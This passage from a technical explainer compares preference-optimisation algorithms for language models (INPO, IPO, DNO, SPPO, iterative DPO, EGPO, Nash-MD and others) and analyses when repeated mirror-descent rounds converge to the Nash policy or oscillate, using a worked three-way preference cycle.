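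In the earlier three-way cycle, the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the pairs came from a uniform distribution instead of from this policy, every response would win half of its comparisons. The minimiser would then have $h_t = 0$ for every pair, and the update would contain no preference information.

The two responses must also come from the same policy, because the proof merges an average over $y$ with an average over $y'$. That step fails if, for example, one response comes from $\pi_t$ and the other from a stronger model.

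In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues train only on the best and worst of each prompt's eight responses, rather than on random pairs. If the judge would always label such a pair the same way, the loss for that pair is smallest at $h_t = \eta/2$. The exact update would give $h_t$ this value only if the two responses' win rates differed by 0.5, which is a very large difference. Selecting pairs this way therefore makes the update more aggressive than random pairs would at the same $\eta$, by an amount that depends on the judge and the prompts.

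### The algorithm

With the pair loss, one run of INPO goes as follows:

1. Set $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and choose $\eta$ and $\tau$ with $\eta\tau \le 1$.
2. For each prompt in the round, sample two responses from $\pi_t$.
3. Ask the judge which response is better, and record $y_w$ and $y_l$.
4. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses under $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and combine them into one number per pair, $c = \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}$.
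5. Train the network to minimise the average of $\big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - c - \frac{\eta}{2}\big)^2$ over the pairs. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$.
6. Return to step 2, and after $T$ rounds keep the last policy, $\pi_{T+1}$.

Both anchors stay fixed during a round, so $c$ needs to be computed only once per pair. The judge gives one binary answer per pair and does not need to estimate a probability.

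### One pair in numbers

Take the cycle again, with the same current policy, a uniform reference, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\eta = 2$. The share of the reference is $\eta\tau = 0.1$ and the target is $\eta/2 = 1$. Suppose we sample A and B from $\pi_t$, and the judge prefers A. The reference gives A and B equal probability, so $c = 0.9\log 2 \approx 0.62$. If training starts from $\pi_t$, the log-ratio is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which gives $h_t \approx 0.07$ and a loss of $(0.07 - 1)^2 \approx 0.87$.

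The exact update has $h_t = 2 \times (0.533 - 0.417) \approx 0.23$ for this pair. Its loss is 0.59 if the judge prefers A and 1.52 if the judge prefers B. A network trained only on a single label preferring A could reach zero loss at $h_t = 1$, which would make A about 5 times as likely as B, compared with about 2.4 times under the exact update.

Even with unlimited labels, fitting each pair alone would give a different value of $h_t$ from the exact update. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, so the average loss on that pair is smallest at $h_t = \frac{1}{3}$. By the same reasoning, B should be ahead of C by $\frac{1}{3}$, and C ahead of A by $\frac{1}{3}$. No policy can match all three values, because the values of $h_t$ around a loop sum to zero. Minimising the loss over all pairs gives a compromise that puts more weight on common pairs. The result is 0.23 for A over B, 0.03 for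 C over A and 0.27 for C over B, even though the judge usually prefers B to C. C gains on B because it does well against A, the response that $\pi_t$ generates most often.

The loss over all random pairs falls only from 1.00 to 0.98 during this update. The remaining 0.98 is the constant from the proof, which no policy can remove because the labels are unpredictable. If the loss on a small dataset falls much further, the network is probably fitting individual labels.

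In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the converted step size is 200, so the target is 100. At the start of the first round, $h_t = 0$, so every pair has a loss of 10,000. For two responses of 200 tokens each, reaching the target would require the winner's log-probability to rise by an average of 0.25 nats per token and the loser's to fall by the same amount.

### IPO and online IPO

Several other methods use a loss of the same family, and the differences lie in the anchors, the targets and the source of the pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for DPO's over-fitting, has only the fixed reference as its anchor. Its loss is

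$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

This is INPO's pair loss with $\eta\tau = 1$, where $\pi_t$ drops out of $h_t$ and $\eta/2$ becomes $1/(2\tau)$. On a dataset from a fixed policy $\mu$, the minimiser is the best response to $\mu$ in the game with the reference penalty. If we instead collect fresh pairs from $\pi_t$ each round and minimise the loss fully, we get exactly the greedy update.

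Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO uses the same formula but generates new pairs for every gradient step, which makes it a different algorithm from greedy IPO in rounds. It never minimises the loss against a fixed opponent, so $1/\tau$ sets the target but is not a step size, and the optimiser's learning rate governs how quickly the policy changes. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the loss is stationary only at the Nash policy. Its expected gradient also points in the same direction as the self-play gradient, where a policy does gradient ascent on its payoff against a frozen copy of itself.

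INPO behaves like online IPO at the very start of a round. If training starts from $\pi_t$, the first gradient of the pair loss is

$$-4\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tau\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

For a fixed $\tau$, the step size $\eta$ changes only the length of this gradient. It also affects the gradient's direction once the policy has moved away from $\pi_t$.

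Calandriello and colleagues show that online IPO and Nash-MD have the same gradient only when Nash-MD mixes none of the reference policy into its opponent, which makes it plain self-play. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the two as equivalent without this condition. For other mixtures, Calandriello and colleagues propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the mixed policy. It has the same fixed point as the gradient version of Nash-MD but a different gradient. At that fixed point, the mixed policy is the Nash policy of a game with a larger penalty, $\tau/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the reference. For example, a weight of one quarter raises the penalty by a third.

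### REBEL, DNO and SPPO

Three methods from 2024 set $\tau = 0$, so their only anchor is $\pi_t$. Their target contains a measured quantity instead of a constant.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from a reward function and fit the policy to differences in reward:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right] - [r(y) - r(y')]\right)^2$$

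Multiplying this loss by $\eta^2$ gives $L_t$ without the reference penalty and with rewards in place of win rates, and $\eta$ has the same meaning in both losses. If the fit is perfect for every pair, the result is exactly the mirror descent update for the reward. Gao and colleagues call that condition much stronger than ordinary supervised learning can ensure, and their main guarantee needs only a small average error on the training distribution. Because the target contains the rewards themselves, the second response in a pair may come from a fixed dataset.

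Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) aims at win rates. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, define the reward of a response as its win rate against $\pi_t$, which makes the target the mirror descent update with $\tau = 0$. Their parameter multiplies the KL divergence, so it is the inverse of $\eta$. Instead of a squared error, DNO uses the cross-entropy between two probabilities,

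$$\sigma\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right]\right)$$

The loss is smallest when the two are equal for every pair, so minimising it would give the exact update if the win rates were exact, but nobody has exact win rates. DNO can also use responses from a stronger teacher model, for the same reason that REBEL can use old data.

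Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) estimates them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, aim at the same update as DNO, with $\eta$ as defined here, but treat each response separately:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left[\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right)^2$$

The estimate $\hat{P}$ comes from comparing several sampled responses, so the number of judge calls grows with the square of the number of samples. The loss has no second response to subtract, so the normalising constant does not cancel, and SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. This is exact only if every response has a win rate of one half; otherwise the true value is larger. In the cycle example without a reference penalty, the target probabilities sum to 1.006 when $\eta = 2$, which is harmless. When $\eta = 20$, they sum to 1.50,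 and no policy can match them.

Wu and colleagues defend SPPO's separate treatment of the winner and loser with an objection to pairwise losses that also applies to INPO. A loss on pairs constrains only the gap between winner and loser. If training lowers the log-probability of both by the same amount, $h_t$ does not change, and the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data. Normalisation would rule this out if the loss included every possible pair, but real datasets often have one pair per prompt. SPPO instead gives the winner and the loser separate targets. This is an advantage in principle, though INPO scored higher than SPPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

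The same $\eta$ also gives the two methods different target gaps when each prompt has only one labelled pair. SPPO's targets are $\eta/2$ for the winner and $-\eta/2$ for the loser, a gap of $\eta$, while INPO's target gap is $\eta/2$. Over many random pairs, the two losses have the same target separation, apart from SPPO's approximate constant. Wu and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of losses also gives IPO a gap of $\eta$, double the value in the original IPO loss.

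### Iterative DPO

Developers often simply repeat DPO on fresh pairs. Some versions keep the original reference throughout, and others replace it with $\pi_t$ at the start of each round. The second kind has the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_t(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the usual DPO coefficient. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with reward $r$, and each round finds the exact minimiser, then

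$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi_{T+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(T\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

This is mirror descent on a fixed reward with $\tau = 0$ and $\eta = 1/\beta$. As before, $T$ rounds on a fixed reward are equivalent to one round with coefficient $\beta/T$. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the odds between them grow by a factor of 4 in one round and 64 in three. With a fixed reference, the total growth would remain a factor of 4 however many rounds followed.

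The correspondence with the preference game is looser because DPO uses log-odds, while mirror descent uses win rates. When there are only two responses and 80% of people prefer the first, the log-odds are 1.39, but the win rates differ by 0.3. The update for the game would need $\eta \approx 4.6/\beta$ to move as far as DPO does. The factor multiplying $1/\beta$ is about 4 when preferences are close to even and grows as they become more one-sided, so no single conversion from $\beta$ to $\eta$ works for all pairs.

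The two approaches also converge to different policies. In the same example, with a fixed uniform reference and a penalty of 1, the DPO policy has odds of 4 to 1 and the Nash policy has odds of about 1.35 to 1. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the Nash policy is a stationary point of online DPO only if the preference is exactly even. When preferences violate Bradley-Terry, there is no reward for DPO to recover, and its minimiser depends on which pairs are in the data.

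Rosset and colleagues nevertheless use DPO with a moving reference in DNO-Prct, their practical version of DNO. They keep only pairs in which one response is much better than the other, reasoning that DNO's target probability is then close to 1 and its cross-entropy reduces to the DPO loss. But two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the target cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. They therefore multiply the win rates and the KL coefficient by the same constant, which leaves the ideal update unchanged and brings the target closer to 1. If two win rates differ by 0.5, a constant of about 6 raises the target to 0.95. The step size in terms of win rates is then $6/\beta$, not $1/\beta$.

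Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented DNO-Prct and listed further departures from the theory. The judge rates responses from 0 to 6, and a large gap in ratings is not a calibrated measure of the difference in win rates. The model generates its responses only at the start of each round, so they match the policy less as training proceeds. The training data also include a teacher's responses and pairs from earlier rounds. Tsai and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in every run, and note that testing the scaling argument would require a sweep over $\beta$.

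| Method | Anchor | Target for the log-ratio | η as used here | Match with mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | π_t and π_ref | constant, η/2 | 1/η(INPO) | exact for random pairs from π_t |
| IPO, new pairs each round | π_ref | constant, 1/(2τ) | 1/τ | exact, but always the greedy update |
| Online IPO | π_ref | constant, 1/(2τ) | none; the optimiser learning rate sets the pace | same fixed point |
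| REBEL | π_t | reward difference | η | exact for rewards, if the fit is perfect |
| DNO | π_t | win-rate difference | inverse of its KL coefficient | exact with true win rates |
| SPPO | π_t | estimated win rate, one response at a time | η | approximate normalising constant |
| Iterative DPO, moving reference | π_t | none; logistic loss on labels | 1/β | exact for rewards under Bradley-Terry |

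## When do repeated rounds settle, and when do they oscillate?

The regret bound applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers keep only the last one. Whether that last policy approaches the Nash policy depends on the reference penalty τ and the step size η. To isolate their effect, we first assume that every round performs the mirror descent update exactly, with the true win rates.

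### Why the average converges while the policy circles

Without a reference penalty, each round multiplies the probability of a response by $\exp(\eta P(y \succ \pi_t))$ and renormalises. Suppose the Nash policy $\pi^*$ uses every response, as it does in the three-way cycle. Every response then wins exactly half the time against $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ also wins exactly half the time against every policy. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over $\pi^*$ gives the change in distance over one round:

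$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} - \frac{\eta}{2}$$

The policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm is at least $\eta/2$. The distance therefore never falls. It rises whenever some responses do better than others against $\pi_t$, by roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates. A smaller $\eta$ slows this increase but can't reverse it.

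The policy drifts outwards because each update is based on the policy's previous position. When A is common, C gains. Once C is common, B gains, and C is no longer a good response. With tiny steps the outward drift becomes negligible, and the policy follows a nearly closed loop.

The loop also explains why the average policy behaves much better. In each round, the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities changes by η times the difference between their win rates. After a full loop the log-ratio is back where it started, so those differences sum to zero. All responses therefore have the same win rate when averaged over the loop, and this is also their win rate against the average policy. In the three-way cycle, only the uniform mixture has this property, so the average is the Nash policy even though no single policy on the loop is.

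*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the last policies of many no-regret algorithms, including mirror descent, can cycle or even behave chaotically in simple two-player games.

### A three-way cycle, worked out

A reference penalty pulls the policy towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and we can calculate when this pull is strong enough for the rounds to settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\frac{1}{2} + a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is uniform. The Nash policy is then uniform for any τ. A policy that started at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would never change, so suppose training starts from a slightly non-uniform policy.

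Let $d_t(y) = \log(3\pi_t(y))$ be the deviation of a response's log-probability from its equilibrium value. For small deviations, $\pi_t(y) - \frac{1}{3} \approx d_t(y)/3$. The win rate of A is $\frac{1}{2} + a\,[\pi_t(B) - \pi_t(C)]$, so the update becomes

$$d_{t+1}(A) = (1-\eta\tau)\, d_t(A) + \frac{\eta a}{3}\,\big[d_t(B) - d_t(C)\big]$$

and similarly for B and C. The first term shrinks the deviation, and the second rotates it around the cycle. This linear map has the eigenvalues

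$$\lambda = 1 - \eta\tau \pm i\,\frac{\eta a}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad |\lambda|^2 = (1-\eta\tau)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 a^2}{3}$$

Each round multiplies the squared distance from the Nash policy by $|\lambda|^2$. The Nash policy is locally stable, meaning that small deviations die out, if this number is below 1:

$$\eta < \frac{2\tau}{\tau^2 + a^2/3}$$

The pull towards the centre grows in proportion to η and the overshoot grows with η², so the overshoot exceeds the pull once η passes a certain limit. Convergence is fastest when η is half that limit.

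With $a = 0.4$ (each response beats the next 90% of the time) and $\tau = 0.1$, the step size limit is about 3.2, and convergence is fastest at about 1.6. At that step size, the policy spirals inwards, taking about 15 rounds for a full turn. The KL divergence, which behaves like a squared distance near the centre, should shrink by about 16% per round. The greedy update has $\eta = 10$ and $|\lambda| \approx 2.3$, so it more than doubles a small deviation every round.

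The linear approximation holds only near the centre. As a check, the table below shows the results of the full update starting from a policy well away from the centre, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Round | KL(π* ‖ π_t), η = 1.6 | KL(π* ‖ π_t), η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.73 |

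With the moderate step, the policy converges at about the predicted rate. The greedy policy oscillates indefinitely, giving about 98% of its probability to one response and switching to a different one every round. No log-ratio to the reference can exceed $1/\tau$, so the oscillation stays bounded.

With $\tau = 0$, $|\lambda|^2 = 1 + \eta^2a^2/3$, which is above 1 for every η, so the deviation grows at any step size. It doubles about every 27 rounds at $\eta = 1$ and about every 2,600 at $\eta = 0.1$, so a short run with small steps can look stable even though it isn't.

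For the earlier one-round example, in which $a = 1/6$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the same formula gives a step-size limit of 8.5, which is why a step of 2 brought the policy closer to the Nash policy and a step of 20 took it further away. The published INPO settings use a much larger step, $\eta = 200$, with $\eta\tau = 1/3$. With these settings, exact updates would settle in this cycle only if $a$ were below about 0.0065, meaning that each response beats the next less than 50.7% of the time.

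Other preferences give eigenvalues of the same form, $1 - \eta\tau \pm i\eta\omega$, and the limit becomes $2\tau/(\tau^2 + \omega^2)$ for the largest ω. With three responses,

$$\omega = \sqrt{\pi^*(A)\,\pi^*(B)\,\pi^*(C)}\;\big|k_{AB} + k_{BC} + k_{CA}\big|, \qquad k_{AB} = P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The sum of the $k$ terms measures how cyclic the preferences are, and the square root measures how evenly the Nash policy spreads its probability. If one response has nearly all the probability, ω is close to zero and every η up to the greedy value is locally stable. With only two responses, ω is exactly zero.

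A policy may never get close enough to a locally stable point to settle there. In the earlier example with a fourth response, D, the greedy method would stay at D if it started there, but it never reaches D from A.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Two of the methods already described come with a bound on the last policy from any starting distance. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2$$

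and for the mirror descent update behind INPO, Zhang and colleagues prove, in the notation used here,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + 8C^2\eta^2, \qquad C = \max(B\tau, 1)$$

where $B$ is an assumed limit on the size of $\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$.

The INPO proof starts from a one-round inequality similar to the one behind the regret bound. In each round, the distance to $\pi^*$ changes by at most η times the policy's advantage over $\pi^*$, plus an error of order $\eta^2$. The advantage has two parts. The first, $\frac{1}{2} - J(\pi^*, \pi_t)$, can't be positive because the Nash policy never scores below one half. The second, $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t)$, comes from the reference penalty and shrinks the distance. If $\tau = 0$, the second part disappears and only the error is certain to remain.

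With a constant η, applying either inequality repeatedly stops lowering the bound once the shrinkage in each round equals the added error. The bound levels off at $2\eta/\tau$ for Nash-MD and $8C^2\eta/\tau$ for INPO. Guaranteeing 0.1 nats with $\tau = 0.1$ would require $\eta = 0.005$ for Nash-MD, far below the limit of 3.2 for mirror descent to remain stable on the cycle.

To remove this floor, both papers let the step size decay as

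$$\eta_t = \frac{2}{\tau(t+2)}$$

The reference's share, $\eta_t\tau$, is then 2/3 in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 2/5 in the third. After $T$ rounds, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T)$ is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ for Nash-MD and $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$ for INPO. These worst-case bounds fall slowly. With $\tau = 0.1$, the Nash-MD bound takes about 8,000 rounds to reach 0.1 nats.

### How Nash-MD's opponent differs

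Nash-MD's update differs from mirror descent only in the opponent, which is the geometric average of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $\pi_t$. This average changes less from round to round because it stays closer to the reference.

In the three-way cycle, this change multiplies the rotating part of each eigenvalue by $1 - \eta\tau$, giving $\lambda = (1-\eta\tau)(1 \pm i\eta a/\sqrt{3})$. With $a = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.1$, $|\lambda|$ stays below 1 for every $\eta$ up to 10, so Nash-MD has no stability limit in the sensible range.

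However, with a constant η, Nash-MD generally does not settle at the Nash policy $\pi^*$. That policy is a fixed point of mirror descent, but in Nash-MD the opponent there would be a blend of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Like IPO-MD, Nash-MD settles where the blend is the Nash policy for a larger penalty, here $\tau/(1-\eta\tau)$. At $\eta\tau = 1$, the opponent is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the policy moves in one round to the best reply to the reference and stays there, although this is usually not the Nash policy. The bias does not appear in the cycle because its Nash policy and its reference are both uniform. A decaying η removes the bias, because the blend approaches $\pi_t$ as η shrinks.

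### Is INPO's assumption justified?

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that the INPO paper never verifies the limit $B$ in its theorem and that doing so is not straightforward. Their own appendix uses $B \le 1/\tau$, but to get this bound they assume that the largest log-ratio occurs at the Nash policy.

The assumption holds for exact updates. As the running total of past win rates showed, no log-ratio exceeds $1/\tau$ when η is constant and $\eta\tau \le 1$. The same bound holds for the decaying schedule, because each new log-ratio, before normalisation, is still a weighted average of the old one and $P(y \succ \pi_t)/\tau$, both of which lie between 0 and $1/\tau$. The theorem therefore holds with $B = 1/\tau$ and $C = 1$.

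Centring the gradient's entries around zero, as in the regret bound, also lowers INPO's error term from $8\eta^2$ to $2\eta^2$, the same as Nash-MD's.

The bound also lacks a factor that Munos and colleagues attribute to earlier work on the same mirror descent update: the inverse of the smallest positive probability under the reference. They cite a last-iterate result for MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations, in which the speed of convergence depends on this factor. It is extremely large for a language model.

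The objection is stronger for real training, because a network that fits each round imperfectly does not follow the weighted average above, and its log-ratios can fall outside the range.

### Two verdicts on mirror descent

In a table of convergence guarantees, Zhou and colleagues list online mirror descent as converging only on average, but INPO as converging in the last iterate. Yet they don't implement INPO separately because they consider it a minor modification of online mirror descent. Their update for online mirror descent is the one used here, with the same reference penalty.

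The two entries differ because they come from different proofs. The standard regret argument works for any convex losses, but it gives a guarantee only for the average iterate. The cycle shows that plain mirror descent has no stronger guarantee without a reference penalty ($\tau = 0$). These methods use the penalty, and its extra shrinkage term gives the last-iterate bound, so "average only" is too pessimistic for them.

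The same table includes an even stronger result under another name. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on magnetic mirror descent, a method by Samuel Sokota and colleagues that keeps the reference penalty exact in each round instead of using its gradient. By the earlier conversion for an exact reference penalty, a magnetic step size of $\eta_M$ is equivalent to an ordinary step size of $\eta = \eta_M/(1 + \eta_M\tau)$.

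Magnetic mirror descent has a last-iterate guarantee without a floor. If $\eta_M \le \tau/L^2$, then each round multiplies the bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t)$ by $1/(1+\eta_M\tau)$. The constant $L$ limits how much the win rates can change when the opponent changes. In terms of the ordinary step size, the condition and the result are

$$\eta \le \frac{\tau}{\tau^2 + L^2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t)$$

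Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, $L = 1/2$ is always enough. With $\tau = 0.1$, any η up to about 0.38 therefore works for every set of preferences and every starting point. For the cycle with $a = 0.4$, $L$ is 0.4, so the condition allows η up to 0.59. The local limit of 3.2 is about five times higher, as expected, because the theorem covers all starting points.

The floor of order $\eta/\tau$ for mirror descent comes from the proof rather than the algorithm, at least when $\eta$ is small. With exact updates and a small enough constant step size, mirror descent converges to the Nash policy at a geometric rate, though noise from sampled comparisons changes this.

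However, the permitted step size shrinks with τ. When τ is small, the best η is roughly proportional to τ, and progress per round is roughly proportional to $\eta\tau$, hence to $\tau^2$. In the cycle, reducing the KL divergence a thousandfold at the best step size takes about 40 rounds with $\tau = 0.1$ and about 3,700 with $\tau = 0.01$. A developer would want a weak reference penalty (small τ) to follow the preferences closely, so several papers look for ways around this limit.

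### Optimism

One remedy is to anticipate the opponent's next move. Optimistic mirror descent assumes that the latest change in the win rates will continue, and without a reference penalty its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\,\big[2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\big]\Big)$$

If C's win rate has started to fall, the update already gives C less credit than its current win rate suggests.

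Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models as Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Their implementation trains two policies per round on the same preference pairs, so it needs no extra calls to the judge. They prove that the average policy's duality gap shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for plain mirror descent. The step size in their theorem is at most 1/2 and does not depend on $T$, whereas the standard regret bound requires smaller steps for longer runs.

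The theorem covers only the average policy, but ONPO returns the last one. In the three-way cycle the last policy converges locally, even with $\tau = 0$, provided that $\eta < 1/a$. For $a = 0.4$ the step size limit is 2.5, whereas plain mirror descent has no stable step size. But the cycle is a favourable case. Cai and colleagues report a lower bound from their earlier work showing that the last policy of this optimistic update can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games.

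Their own solution is to have each player use the running average as its actual policy. Because win rates are linear in the opponent, a player can use the difference between successive rounds to recover what it needs to continue learning. The last policy is then the average, and its duality gap is of order $\log d/T$ for $d$ responses. This is still difficult with a language model, because the network would have to learn to reproduce the average of all the earlier policies. The method also can't include a KL penalty, which would break the linearity it needs.

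### Extragradient and Mirror Prox

A more direct way to anticipate the opponent is to take a trial step. The extragradient method computes a trial policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$ with the usual mirror descent update. It then goes back to $\pi_t$ and repeats the update, this time with win rates against the trial policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})\big)$$

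Ideally, each round would measure win rates against $\pi_{t+1}$ itself. In the cycle, this version is stable for every η, but it is hard to compute because it defines $\pi_{t+1}$ in terms of itself. The trial policy approximates $\pi_{t+1}$, but using it requires a second set of win rates in every round.

In the cycle with $a = 0.4$, the extragradient method is locally stable for η up to 4.3 with $\tau = 0$ and about 5.0 with $\tau = 0.1$. The limit barely depends on τ, so a weak penalty no longer requires tiny steps. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\eta = 3$, the method reduces KL divergence by a factor of 1,000 in about 19 rounds, compared with about 3,700 for plain mirror descent.

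Zhou and colleagues use this update in Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). For exact updates they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T) \le (1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_0), \qquad \eta \le \frac{1}{\tau + 2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. With ten responses and $\tau = 0.1$, η can be at most 0.047. With the $10^{500}$ possible responses of a language model, the permitted step size is effectively zero.

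The dependence on $|\mathcal{Y}|$ appears to come from one loose step in the proof. To bound how much a change in policy can change the win rates, Zhou and colleagues use the largest row sum of the preference matrix, which can be as large as $|\mathcal{Y}|$. The inequality still holds if the row sum is replaced by the largest single entry, which is at most 1. The condition then becomes $\eta \le 1/(\tau + 3)$, or about 0.32 when $\tau = 0.1$.

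*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves a convergence rate that doesn't depend on the number of responses. Its method, Nash Mirror Prox, also takes a trial step and then a real one, but it keeps the reference penalty exact. After conversion, the two steps are the same as EGPO's. The method's step size can be at most 2τ, which gives a weight of at least 1/2 to the KL divergence to the last policy. In the convention used here, η can therefore be as large as $1/(\frac{1}{2} + \tau)$, or 1.67 when $\tau = 0.1$. At that setting, the paper's bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_K)$ after $K$ rounds is $5 \times 1.2^{-K}$ nats. This bound falls below 0.01 after 35 rounds, whereas Nash-MD's bound with the decaying schedule takes about 80,000.

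Both papers also use a small τ to approximate the Nash policy of the game without a penalty. Zhou and colleagues set $\tau = \varepsilon/(4\log|\mathcal{Y}|)$ with a uniform reference to reach a duality gap of ε. Cai and colleagues note that such schemes require the developer to choose the target accuracy in advance, and that the guarantee applies only near the end of the run.

The table compares these updates in the cycle with $a = 0.4$. The middle columns come from the local calculation, and the last column gives the conditions proven for general preferences.

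| Update | Stable η, τ = 0 | Stable η, τ = 0.1 | Proven for exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | none | below 3.2 | last policy, η up to τ/(τ² + L²) |
| Nash-MD | none | all up to 10 (greedy) | last policy, decaying η |
| Optimism (ONPO) | below 2.5 | ONPO has no penalty | average policy, η up to 1/2 |
| Extragradient (EGPO, Nash Mirror Prox) | below 4.3 | below 5.0 | last policy, η up to 1/(1/2 + τ) |

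### A slowly moving reference

Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary update but change the reference. Their method, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), trains for a fixed number of rounds with a strong pull towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the current policy and repeats. Each phase approaches the Nash policy of a penalised game. They prove that if every phase reached that policy exactly, each new reference would be closer to the Nash policy of the original game, and the references would converge to it.

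A developer can then keep τ large, which keeps the usable step size large, without a permanent bias towards the starting model. In the three-way cycle, even greedy rounds are locally stable once τ exceeds $a/\sqrt{3}$, which is 0.23 for $a = 0.4$.

However, the reference must move slowly. If it moved every round, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would always equal $\pi_t$, and the update would reduce to mirror descent with $\tau = 0$, which spirals outwards. A moving reference also protects less against reward hacking, because it no longer ties the policy to the original model.

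### Simulations with exact updates

Zhou and colleagues tested several of these methods on random games with ten responses each, where they could compute every update exactly. They drew the preference probability for each pair of responses uniformly between 0 and 1, so the preferences were often cyclic. Each policy was a table with one number per response, and the reference policy was random. They measured the duality gap at several values of τ, using the same η for every method at a given τ.

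EGPO's gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as its theorem predicts, until it reached the limit of numerical precision, about $10^{-6}$. EGPO's lead was greatest at $\tau = 0.01$, the weakest penalty. With larger penalties, plain mirror descent did about as well. Zhou and colleagues find this surprising, given that the guarantee in their table covers only the average, but the geometric rate for the penalised game predicts it.

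Nash-MD also converged geometrically, but to a policy with a larger gap. Zhou and colleagues think this confirms the floor in Munos and colleagues' theorem. The shifted fixed point explains the gap more specifically. The simulations gave the reference policy a constant weight of 0.125 in the opponent, so the blended policy should settle at the Nash policy for a penalty about 14% too large.

Online IPO with both responses drawn from the current policy did not converge at a geometric rate, even with exact gradients. This is probably because its gradient gives little weight to responses the policy rarely produces, so their probabilities adjust slowly.

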